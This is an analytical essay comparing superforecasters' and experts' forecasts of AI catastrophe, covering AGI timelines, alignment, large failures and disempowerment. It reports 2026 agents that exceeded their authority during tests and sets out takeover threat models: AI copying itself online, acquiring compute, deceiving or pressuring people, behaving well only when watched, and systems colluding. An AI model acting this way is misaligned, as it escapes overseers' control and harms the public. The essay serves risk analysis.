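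The AGI rows deserve more weight, because the answers about transformative AI contradict each other. The same survey asked for the chance of a year with growth above 15% by 2100, which can't be lower than the chance of one by 2070. Yet the AI experts' median for 2100 was 5%, a third of their figure for 2070. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 3%, also slightly lower than their figure for 2070. If the answers for 2100 are closer to what people believed, the groups differ by a factor of only 1.7 on the arrival of transformative AI.

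The answers on AGI have a milder version of this problem. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%.

FRI also estimated the probability indirectly, by putting some of the superforecasters' tournament forecasts into Cotra's model of when developers will be able to afford enough computing for transformative AI. The result was about 35% by 2070, roughly nine times the superforecasters' direct answer. This doesn't show what they thought, because FRI kept Cotra's assumptions about how much computing is necessary, and Cotra defines transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution instead of by a growth rate. But someone could hold moderate views on each input without noticing that together they make transformative AI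 fairly likely.

### How Good Judgment's panel reached both 80% and 40%

In May 2023 Good Judgment's superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, but AGI only 40%.

Carlsmith's premise requires only that it become possible and financially feasible to build an APS system, which needs to beat the best humans at only some tasks. The premise could be true even if nobody had built one. The AGI question requires the technology to exist and to be able to do any job a human can do, at a cost of $25 an hour or less. An AI that could plan military campaigns better than any general but couldn't repair a boiler would meet Carlsmith's standard but not the AGI question's. The same is true of a superb AI scientist that cost $1,000 an hour to run, provided that someone could afford it.

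AGI should therefore come later than APS systems, so a gap between the forecasts makes sense. If every AGI would also count as an APS system, the two figures imply an even chance that AGI will exist by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then. That is reasonable, because APS systems might not become feasible until the 2060s, and cheap robots that can do the work of nurses and plumbers might take longer.

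The panel's forecast for the end of the century is harder to explain. The panel gave AGI a 60% chance by 2100 but gave APS systems 80% by 2070, so AGI would take more than 30 years longer to reach 80%. The definitions justify a gap, but probably not one this large, because AI that surpassed the best human scientists would presumably help its owners make AI cheaper and more general. A delay that long would need some persistent obstacle, perhaps in robotics or regulation.

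The $25 test is also close to the FRI survey's standard of AI that could cheaply replace human labour, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 13% chance a few months earlier. The two groups of superforecasters differed threefold on nearly the same question, while superforecasters and AI experts who answered the same question in FRI's survey differed by a factor of 1.5. The threefold gap may reflect the release of GPT-4 between the surveys, the different panels, or the lack of prizes and team discussion in FRI's survey.

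Doubts about whether AGI will arrive can lower a forecast of catastrophe only by a limited factor. If all the danger comes from AGI that exists by 2070, someone who puts its arrival at 40% would raise their estimate of the total risk by a factor of 2.5 on learning that it was certain to arrive, and someone who puts it at 13% would raise theirs nearly eightfold. These doubts may be an important reason the tournament's superforecasters gave low forecasts, but the AI experts were almost as doubtful about arrival and still gave much higher ones.

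### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025, FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first results from 339 experts. The survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. AGI had to be a commercially available system that met two conditions:

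- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would fail the test if it couldn't also beat nearly all architects. In other ways the test is easier than Good Judgment's, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than a person.

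The forecasters first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasters then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

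These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. With that included, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' chance is about 40% by 2047. In 2022, the comparable forecasts for 2050 on the Bostrom question were 46% among the AI experts and 20.5% among the superforecasters. The experts' figure has hardly changed, while the superforecasters' has about doubled. The forecasters and the definition are different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

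Better evidence of convergence comes from a question that 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel answered twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in this survey. They forecast AI's level in 2040 on a scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups in nine months.

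The superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts on a narrower measure of ability. METR, which tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The panel forecast when an AI would first succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

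When the survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from that level, so even 2028 may be too late a forecast for reaching it.

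Summaries of the next two surveys, which ended in June and July 2026, give no new date for AGI.

### How much the dates matter

The timing of AGI affects the risk of catastrophe by 2100 even if everyone agrees on how dangerous AGI is. Suppose, for illustration, that once AGI exists there is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year. If AGI arrives in 2050, the risk by 2100 is about 22%. If it arrives in 2047, the risk is about 23%, so the three years between the panel's medians hardly matter. But if it arrives in 2080, the risk falls to about 10%. A sceptic who expects AGI late in the century can therefore give a much lower forecast for 2100 without thinking that AGI is any safer.

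The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under slow and rapid AI progress, using the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. The experts' median was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. If two people accepted both of these forecasts, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their overall forecasts of catastrophe would differ fivefold.

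Superforecasters and experts disagree far less about the speed of progress. *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Karger's team in which 38 superforecasters, 52 AI specialists, 69 economists and 401 members of the public assigned probabilities to different speeds of progress by 2030. The groups gave broadly similar answers, though the superforecasters leaned somewhat towards slow progress. Their disagreement about speed should therefore lead to much less than a fivefold gap in risk, although slow progress before 2030 is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2050 or 2090. In the adversarial collaboration, two groups that almost agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 still differed about 250-fold on the risk.

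Similar medians can also hide wide disagreement within each group. Two groups with medians of 2047 and 2050 could each include people who expect AGI within five years and people who don't expect it this century. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters who expect AGI in the same year may still imagine different worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked about economic growth in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. The experts' median was 5% a year in advanced economies, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, and close to 6% in developing ones, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%. Most of them thus expect that even with AI that matches the best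 humans at nearly everything, growth will be far below the 15% threshold for transformative AI in FRI's earlier survey. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and imagines an economy growing at 5% has less reason to fear it than someone who expects it in the same year but imagines it transforming the world within a few years.

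## The middle links: misalignment and large-scale harm

Forecasters who agree that powerful AI is coming can still disagree about whether it will do serious damage. Carlsmith's argument covers this question in two premises, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and the superforecasters seem to differ from him in opposite directions on the two. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith notes that the final panel gave a higher probability than he did to alignment being difficult (58% against 40%) but a much lower one to a trillion-dollar failure (25% against 65%).

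Many individuals held this combination of views, so it isn't just an effect of taking medians. In the first round, 11 of the 20 superforecasters who answered both questions gave a higher estimate than Carlsmith for alignment difficulty and a lower one for failures.

Multiplying each person's two answers gives the chance that alignment is hard and a trillion-dollar failure follows, if APS systems are feasible and tempting to build. Carlsmith's figure is 26%. The median is about 27% for the ten expert reviewers who gave clear answers to both questions, and about 11% for the superforecasters. This gap of a little over twofold is smaller than the superforecasters' answers on failures alone would suggest.

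### How alignment can be hard and failures still unlikely

Under the alignment premise, a system counts as safe only if it never seeks power in unintended ways while in use. A system that does so once in a million uses fails that standard, even if it causes little harm.

Testing can't easily show that a system meets a standard like that. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a fault, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand similar uses (because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a popular system might handle a billion requests, and a failure rate of one in a million would produce a thousand failures. Someone could rate alignment as very hard for this reason and still expect most failures to be small.

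For the next premise to be true, several more things must happen. Someone has to deploy a misaligned system, the system has to meet a situation in which it seeks power, people have to miss or mishandle the early signs, and the total damage has to pass $1 trillion by 2070. If a forecaster gives each of these four steps 90%, assuming the earlier ones, the result is 66%, almost exactly Carlsmith's figure. If another gives each step 71%, the result is 25%, the superforecasters' figure. So a fairly modest difference in optimism, repeated four times, would produce the whole gap. (The multiple-stage fallacy is a risk here too.)

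Forecasters also have some choice about which premise reflects their optimism. David Wallace suspected that people will have to understand an AI's goals quite well before they can build an APS system. He gave alignment difficulty 30%, but put failures at 95% if alignment is hard. The software engineer among the expert reviewers raised a similar possibility, that making AI more capable may require better control over its decisions, yet gave alignment difficulty 80% and failures only 10%, which multiply to 8%. Ben Garfinkel, who thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, gave 15% and 50%, which multiply to 7.5%.

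The superforecasters' answers show some of the same trade-off:

| Answer on alignment difficulty | Superforecasters | Their median on high-impact failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 4 | 55% |
| 37.5% to 50% | 9 | 35% |
| 60% or more | 7 | 20% |

The forecasters who thought alignment was hardest expected the least harm if it was hard. Some may have accounted for the same safeguards under different premises. Those who expected alignment to be easy may also have found a world where it was hard more frightening, because imagining it meant supposing they were badly wrong about AI. The groups were small, so the pattern could also be chance.

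### Reasons to expect smaller failures

Much of the case for optimism rests on what AI researchers call warning shots, early accidents that are serious enough to alert people but small enough to recover from. Five of the twelve expert reviewers mentioned them, making them the most common consideration at this link, but the reviewers disagreed about how much they would help. The software engineer thought that warnings and feedback from early use would probably prevent the large failures. The academic computer scientist suggested that the warnings might come from human misuse. If criminals used AI to attack banks, for example, governments might impose controls that also caught systems acting on their own. This reviewer still put the probability of high-impact failures above 80%, and expected such corrections mainly to prevent disempowerment.

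Regulation would be easier if only a few developers could build APS systems, because governments would have fewer companies to inspect. Carlsmith compared the problem to climate change, where everyone benefits from restraint but each country has reasons to keep emitting. The engineer thought the comparison misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build the most advanced AI.

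Developers also have selfish reasons to hold back a dangerous system, since a company doesn't want an AI that steals from it or lies to its staff. But it will act on those reasons only if it notices the problem. The alignment premise already assumes that misaligned systems look attractive on the surface, so a forecaster who relies on developers' caution is also relying on tests that can detect hidden misalignment.

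The size of the damage threshold is another reason for a low answer. Reaching $1 trillion would take a thousand accidents costing $1 billion each, and most technological accidents cost far less than that. But the premise counts the damage that APS systems do collectively, so losses of $25 billion a year for 40 years would be enough. The threshold is also in 2021 dollars, so it shrinks relative to a growing economy. If world output grew by 3% a year, $1 trillion would be about a third as large a share of it in 2060 as in 2021. The threshold is therefore a good reason to doubt that early failures will qualify, but a weaker reason to doubt that the total damage will after decades of using APS systems everywhere.

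The 2070 deadline probably also explains some of the lowest answers, since APS systems that arrived late would have little time to do so much damage, but it probably doesn't explain the overall gap. In the first round, the seven superforecasters who gave APS systems a 35% chance or less by 2070 had a median of 5% for high-impact failures, while the other fourteen had a median of about 39%. That was still well below Carlsmith's 65%, although most of the fourteen thought APS systems at least as likely by 2070 as he did. In May 2023, the panel's median for failures fell to 25% even though its median for APS systems by 2070 rose to 80%.

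### Why many experts expect larger ones

The experts who gave high answers doubted that people would behave as sensibly as this optimism requires. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thought that people could fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith had treated deployment decisions too much as rational cost-benefit calculations and paid too little attention to human biases. For example, a manager who has spent three years on a product may find reasons to believe that it is safe. Lifland went further and argued that someone might deploy a system that didn't even look attractive.

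Competition makes this worse because safety then depends on the least careful developer. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. But developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. A public accident at one company might make the rest more careful, or a rival's early release might make them hurry. The disagreement between the engineer and Lifland, who thought Carlsmith gave too little weight to the problem of many actors, is largely about which of these reactions to expect. The engineer's point about climate change is strongest while advanced AI is very expensive, and weakens if later developers can copy it cheaply.

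Tests can also miss faults that appear only in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it look accurate on past records even though a prediction is of little use once treatment has begun.

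This was an ordinary mistake, not scheming by the software. A capable system with goals of its own could cause a harder problem by behaving well whenever it suspects a test and waiting for a better opportunity. Three thousand clean results would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in use, because the tests would no longer resemble real situations. The sepsis example is good evidence that testing fails, but it is weaker evidence that the failures will be enormous, because it also shows that people can find a serious fault after deployment and long before it does a trillion dollars of damage.

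Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, who later worked at OpenAI, thought correcting misaligned systems would be relatively easy unless AI improved extremely fast or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. In either case, people would have no small early failures to learn from.

Shared faults make it less likely that a small failure will give warning of a large one. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If their faults are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, so people will probably get a warning soon while nearly all the other systems still work. If the systems are copies with the same hidden fault, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second a decade without failures is likely and is only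 weak evidence that the systems are safe.

Kokotajlo, who gave high-impact failures a 90% chance, thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, and that there were many reasons suitable ones might never come. An early failure might be too small to alarm anyone, or people might blame it on a careless user. But if AI improved gradually and companies used many different systems, many small failures would be visible, which would strengthen the optimists' case. A forecast near 0% or 100% is hard to justify without strong views about how suddenly AI will improve.

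### Answers from 0.001% to 100%

Some superforecasters did give answers that extreme. AI Expert #8 and Non-expert #6 were both certain that alignment would be hard, but AI Expert #8 gave a 0.001% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and Non-expert #6 gave 100%.

Of the 21 answers, seven were 7% or less, seven were between 15% and 40%, and seven were 40% or more. Only two were above Carlsmith's 65%. Five of the seven lowest answers came from the ten superforecasters with AI expertise.

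The median is 30%, the answer of AI Expert #3, and the mean is 31%. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work here because one answer is 100%, which has infinite odds. Changing that answer to 99% gives a geometric mean of about 15%, because the answers of 0.001% and 0.054% pull it down strongly. The median would still be 30% if all seven people in the lowest group had answered 7%.

The median for the whole panel is therefore fairly robust, but the median for the ten with AI expertise is not. It is 13.5%, the midpoint between the group's two middle answers, 7% and 20%. The 7% came from AI Expert #4, who probably answered without assuming the earlier premises. This person's other answers imply a conditional figure of about 21%. Using that figure instead would raise the group's median to 20.5% and leave the whole panel's median unchanged. The apparent extra scepticism of superforecasters with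 AI expertise therefore depends a good deal on how one person read the question.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had acted outside their authority, in some cases against other organisations' computers. Several of the incidents happened during tests.

The disclosures are better evidence for the alignment premise than for the one about high-impact failures. They show that careful, well-funded developers can build useful systems that don't reliably stay within their limits. They also weaken the hope that testing will contain the danger, since a system that escapes during a test can do harm. But the damage was far below a trillion dollars. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned task may not seek power more generally, and misconduct in a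 test is not the same as a failure in a deployed product.

The incidents should raise the forecast of high-impact failures less than they might seem to, because that forecast already assumes that alignment is hard. Suppose a forecaster starts with the superforecasters' final medians and thinks such incidents were twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't. The forecaster should then raise the probability that alignment is hard from 58% to 73%. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that, if alignment is hard, the incidents were 1.2 times as likely if a trillion-dollar failure is coming as if it isn't. The forecast for failures then rises only from 25% to 29%, and the probability of both rises from 14.5% to 21%. Other forecasters would choose different ratios, and someone who had already expected such incidents would hardly change either forecast.

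People noticed these failures while they were still small, and developers responded to some by pausing work or delaying a release, as the optimists would predict. But these incidents include only misbehaviour that people could detect, so they can't show how many systems behave well only because they are being watched. That possibility worries the more pessimistic experts most.

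## Why superforecasters doubt that AI would defeat human resistance

If power-seeking AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that they would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, while the superforecasters' final median was 5%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters both assume here that alignment has gone badly wrong, but they disagree about how well people would fight back.

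Whether AI would defeat human resistance depends on governments, armies and markets as well as on AI, so superforecasters are better placed to judge this premise than to judge the technical ones. They earned their title largely on questions about how governments behave, though none of those questions involved an opponent that could copy itself.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) summarises the reasons given by the eleven sceptics in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, nine of whom were superforecasters. Their final median of 0.12% was for extinction or an irrecoverable collapse, not disempowerment, but many of their reasons apply to disempowerment too. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues in more detail that people could stop misaligned systems, and Carlsmith answered him point by point. Aschenbrenner was one of the expert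 reviewers, not a superforecaster, so although his review helps in judging how strong the sceptical case is, it doesn't show what persuaded the superforecasters.

### A forceful response to early damage

Aschenbrenner expects people to act decisively once an AI system causes serious harm. Governments could shut the system down and ban others like it. Researchers could then use safer, narrower AI to work on alignment.

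Carlsmith doubts that governments would agree on a worldwide ban, because it would cover a large, profitable industry that also matters to military power. Like Soares, he thinks few systems would be dangerous enough to frighten every major government but too weak to defeat them.

He also doubts that people would stop every smaller seizure of power. An AI might copy itself onto the internet, quietly make money and improve its abilities. Governments can't respond forcefully to a system they haven't found, and the AI could become another problem that the world lives with, like organised crime.

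A forecast also depends on how many attempts to take power the forecaster assumes AI will make. Suppose people have a 95% chance of defeating any one attempt. A forecaster who assumes a single attempt before 2070 would put the chance of a successful takeover at 5%, while one who assumes ten independent attempts would put the chance that at least one succeeds at about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Carlsmith's premise covers all misaligned power-seeking up to 2070, so a forecaster who pictures only one crisis will probably give too low a probability. But the attempts to gain power wouldn't be independent. People's chances of stopping each one would rise as they learned from earlier attempts and fall as AI became more capable.

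### Chips, electricity and human labour

Aschenbrenner thinks AI would be easy to stop by ordinary military means because it needs chips. The US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy a rogue system's data centres. He believes an AI would need most of the world's computing power, or at least a large share, to take over, and he asks why people would let it have that much.

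Carlsmith replies that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. For example, if a developer trained a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needed ten chips to run, 1% of the training chips could run 100 copies. Designing a biological weapon wouldn't necessarily take a large share of the world's computing power, although making one would require access to physical facilities.

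An AI could also buy more computing power, gain it by hacking, or improve its software to get more from each chip. If its copies were running inside ordinary companies and government departments, there might be no obvious building to bomb. Officials might not be sure that anything was wrong, or might decide that shutting down those services would cost too much.

Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected a "long tail" of jobs to still need people even after AI could do most mental work. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project adds that no supply chain has ever been automated enough to sustain itself without people. An AI that lost its engineers, miners and power-station staff might not keep running for long.

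AI's need for human workers is a better argument against extinction than against disempowerment. An AI that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still rule through them, as human conquerors have often done with the people they conquered. Workers could strike or sabotage equipment, but only if they knew whom they were working for and could organise. They would also lose that power as robots improved.

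### Turning intelligence into physical power

Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm. The group's median forecast was a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work by 2100, so nearly all its doubt was about what AI could do with that intelligence. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

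The typical sceptic thus seems to expect more than three centuries between AI that thinks better than people in nearly every field and AI that is in charge. Good ideas admittedly don't turn into power immediately, because building factories and running experiments takes time, and soldiers take orders from people.

Even so, a three-century delay is hard to justify. If AI did nearly all of a society's research and engineering, it would presumably help build capable robots within decades. The question's wording may explain part of the delay, because AI had to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. A forecaster could expect AI to run most companies by 2150 and still think it fell short of that threshold.

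An AI might also not need robots if it could get people to act for it. Carlsmith suggests that it could deceive, threaten, persuade or trade with them. It might not even have to hide its intentions. He imagines superintelligent chimpanzees who want food and entertainment and are extremely useful when given the right incentives. Some people would employ them despite knowing that they might grab power, because the profits would be so large, and the chimpanzees could end up with a great deal of power.

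That answers the claim that software can do nothing without a body. It is less convincing as an account of how AI could defeat a whole society, because people who work for an AI can change their minds, and others would work against it.

### Rival AI systems

Aschenbrenner sees society as a collection of "depraved agents" who keep one another in check. He writes that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and goals that differ from other countries', but its rivals contain it. Amazon is very powerful and doesn't share all of society's aims, yet society keeps it more or less under control. He expects misaligned AI to face similar limits.

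By the time an APS system causes trouble, many other advanced AI systems should already exist, including narrow ones built to stop hackers. He thinks telling one AI to fight another would be much easier than aligning an AI with human values in general. American and Chinese military AI, for example, would be designed to fight each other. To take over together, such systems would have to go wrong in similar ways from the start and cooperate in deceiving people, without any of them exposing the others.

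Carlsmith argues that people could lose even if the AI systems never cooperated. Human groups compete fiercely and nobody rules the world, but chimpanzees are still powerless against humans. He imagines several AI systems, each maximising clicks on a different website. They are strong enough to hold one another in check, but people can no longer compete with any of them. Rivalry among AI systems protects people only if people and the tools they control remain strong enough to compete.

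Like Lifland, he thinks the systems could all be misaligned without conspiring, because every developer would face the same unsolved problem. An AI that seeks power for itself is an unreliable ally against another AI, and people who wanted it to win would be tempted to give it more resources and independence. Carlsmith agrees that rewarding systems for exposing one another would help, but expects this to be a temporary fix at best as AI becomes more capable.

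He is right that many competing systems aren't enough to keep people safe. The comparison with China and Amazon is also weak, because both are made of people, who think at human speed and can refuse to cooperate. An AI could think much faster and run as many copies of itself as its chips allowed.

However, a temporary fix could matter a lot to a forecast that ends in 2070. If APS systems arrived in 2055 and rivalry among them protected people for 15 years, Carlsmith's premise would be false even if people lost power in 2080. Someone who expected that could give a low probability for 2070 without being optimistic about the long run.

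### Historical precedent

No person, company or state has ever gained power over all of humanity. Each side in the adversarial collaboration relied on a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one being forecast. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans arrived.

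Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for the effects of superhuman AI over 50 years. The averages below give more weight to the comparisons he considered more informative.

| Reference class | Measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species' resources it takes | Near 0–50% | 6.0% |
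| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

He combined these and other comparisons in different ways and got estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He places the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, somewhere between the extinction and resource figures.

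The average share of resources that AI controls doesn't determine the chance of a takeover. An average of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of all resources, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them and otherwise controls none. Only the second case involves any risk of disempowerment.

These starting estimates also aren't conditional on AI being misaligned or having already done a trillion dollars of damage. Adding those conditions should raise the estimates, so the starting estimates are too broad to support either 5% or 40%.

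The absence of extinctions from past inventions can rule out a very high rate of disaster, but it can't distinguish a small rate from a tiny one. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption about an unknown rate, which puts the chance of extinction from the next threatening invention at 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) after *n* such inventions and no extinctions. That is 4.5% after ten inventions and 0.5% after a hundred, so the estimate depends heavily on which inventions count as threatening.

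A common criticism of reference classes is that they lead to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps producing comparisons that support its view. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but argues that some comparisons are more plausible than others. Listing them also shows what a forecast depends on. According to his results, people who rely more on the comparison with humanity's effect on other animals should be more worried about AI.

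Carlsmith admits that anyone who fears a takeover by a single AI has to explain why no human group has ever managed one. He suggests that advanced AI would bring far more powerful technology and much faster change, which could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He adds that power has become more centralised over history. These are reasonable grounds for giving precedent less weight, but not for ignoring it. The lack of any past takeover is somewhat better evidence than the lack of any past extinction, because a takeover, unlike an extinction, could leave people alive to record it.

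### The words "permanently" and "nearly all"

Some answers may be low because the premise requires AI to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. AI-controlled forces might hold a continent for 20 years before people drove them out, or AI might make most economic decisions while governments could still switch it off. Neither outcome would meet that requirement, though either would be an enormous change.

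People might give up power gradually rather than lose it in a war. Aschenbrenner considers a case in which everyone adopts an AI system that seems harmless. Competition pushes them to give it more control, including over their armed forces, and years later it turns on them. He concedes that people would lose in this case, but finds the story implausible. The system would have to behave well through extensive testing and years of use, and even rival powers would have to trust it with their militaries.

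Carlsmith expects many systems, rather than a single trusted one, to gain power in different ways and to take much of it without permission. He also thinks a system with long-term plans and a desire for power would have obvious reasons to deceive people, so he doesn't consider deception a strange extra assumption.

The word "permanently" may also exclude fewer scenarios than it seems to. Human dictators grow old, and they need soldiers and workers who may turn against them. An AI wouldn't age, and with good enough robots it might not need people. So if AI took control of the whole world, there would be less reason to expect it to lose control later.

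### Distrust of long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to give less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than the concerned group did. This could lower a sceptic's forecast even if they did not specifically object to the idea that AI could defeat people.

But general distrust can't easily explain why the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on this premise. It should have lowered their answers on timelines, incentives and alignment too, yet in the first round their typical combined probability for those premises was 21%, the same as his. Perhaps distrust has more effect where there is less to observe. In 2022 people could already see AI improving, companies competing to sell it and systems misbehaving, but nobody had seen AI overpower a government.

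Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed over how to interpret this distrust. One suggested that sceptics can point to history, while worried people have to explain why the future will be different, which takes more steps. Another accepted this explanation but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. This commenter thought that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough.

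The second commenter also thought that people in AI safety had more reason to be biased, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right. This is a fair concern about motives, but it is not evidence about whether a rogue AI could hide its copies.

Human survival can also depend on many steps. In the trillion-dollar case, people would have to recognise the danger, agree on a response, regain control and keep it as AI improved. A third commenter noted that the concerned group itself held that many things must go right to avoid extinction.

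FRI has proposed studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately, and whether the two groups would differ in the same way in other debates. The results would help show how much weight a general distrust of such arguments deserves.

### Which arguments can be tested

The argument that people could find and shut down a rogue AI is partly testable. In the adversarial collaboration, FRI asked both groups what they would think if METR or a similar organisation found before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. It would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%.

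The tenfold rise shows that the sceptics would respond to evidence. But they would still think catastrophe very unlikely, which suggests that they have reasons for doubt besides AI being unable to escape. They may expect people to recover after an escape, or think that killing everyone would be too difficult.

Researchers can also measure how many chips a capable system needs to run, and test whether AI systems report one another's misconduct or help conceal it. Contests between AI attackers and defenders could show which side has the advantage in hacking. However, later systems might behave differently from those tested.

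Evidence about society's response will be harder to interpret. Developers' pauses after the 2026 incidents slightly support the optimists' view, but those pauses didn't require rival governments to cooperate. Nobody can test in advance whether a loss of power would be permanent, or rerun history to see how often a new kind of agent takes over.

### Why the median fell from 13.5% to 5%

When the 21 superforecasters worked alone in September 2022, their answers on disempowerment ranged from 0% (possibly rounded) to 70%. Seven gave 1% or less, eight gave between 4% and 20%, and six gave 29% or more. Only two gave more than Carlsmith's 40%. The published median of 13.5% leaves out one answer of "less than 0.5%", and including it lowers the median to 12%.

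By May 2023 the median had fallen to 5%, but this is weak evidence that the group as a whole changed its mind, because a few people could account for the fall. If all 21 members kept their original answers, adding four new members with answers below 5% would lower the median to 5%. With no new members, the median would also fall to 5% if the two people who had answered 10% and 12% moved to 5%.

Simple conformity doesn't explain the fall in the median well. If everyone had moved halfway towards the group's median, the answers would have become more similar but the median would have stayed the same. If everyone had moved towards the group's mean, which was about 18%, the median would have risen.

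Discussion can also make a group more extreme in whichever direction it already leans. The medians that started at 50% or more rose and those that started below 50% fell, except the median for the catastrophe premise. Group pressure could have caused this, but so could a useful exchange of evidence. If members knew different reasons for doubt, sharing them should have made the group more confident in its doubt.

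News may also have influenced the superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023, six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Good Judgment's superforecasters made their last updates that May, and they may likewise have concluded that governments were more likely to respond in time.

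The sceptics' median in that project rose only from 0.10% to 0.12% after weeks of debate with people who strongly disagreed. Good Judgment's superforecasters mostly debated one another, which may have made it easier for their doubts to grow. But the sceptics were forecasting a different outcome and had much less room to lower their estimates. Comparing the original 21 people's answers in both rounds would show how much of the fall came from new members, but Good Judgment published only the group's final median.

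## From loss of control to extinction

A permanent takeover by AI systems would count as extinction in the 2022 tournament only if AI also reduced the world's population below 5,000. Carlsmith's argument instead requires the loss of power to be an existential catastrophe, which everyone could survive. Carlsmith gave this sixth premise a probability of 95%. The superforecasters' median was 76.5% when they worked alone in 2022 and 40% in May 2023.

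### Whether losing power is an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. A forecaster therefore has to judge both what AI systems would do with the world and how good the result would be.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes three ways people could lose power:

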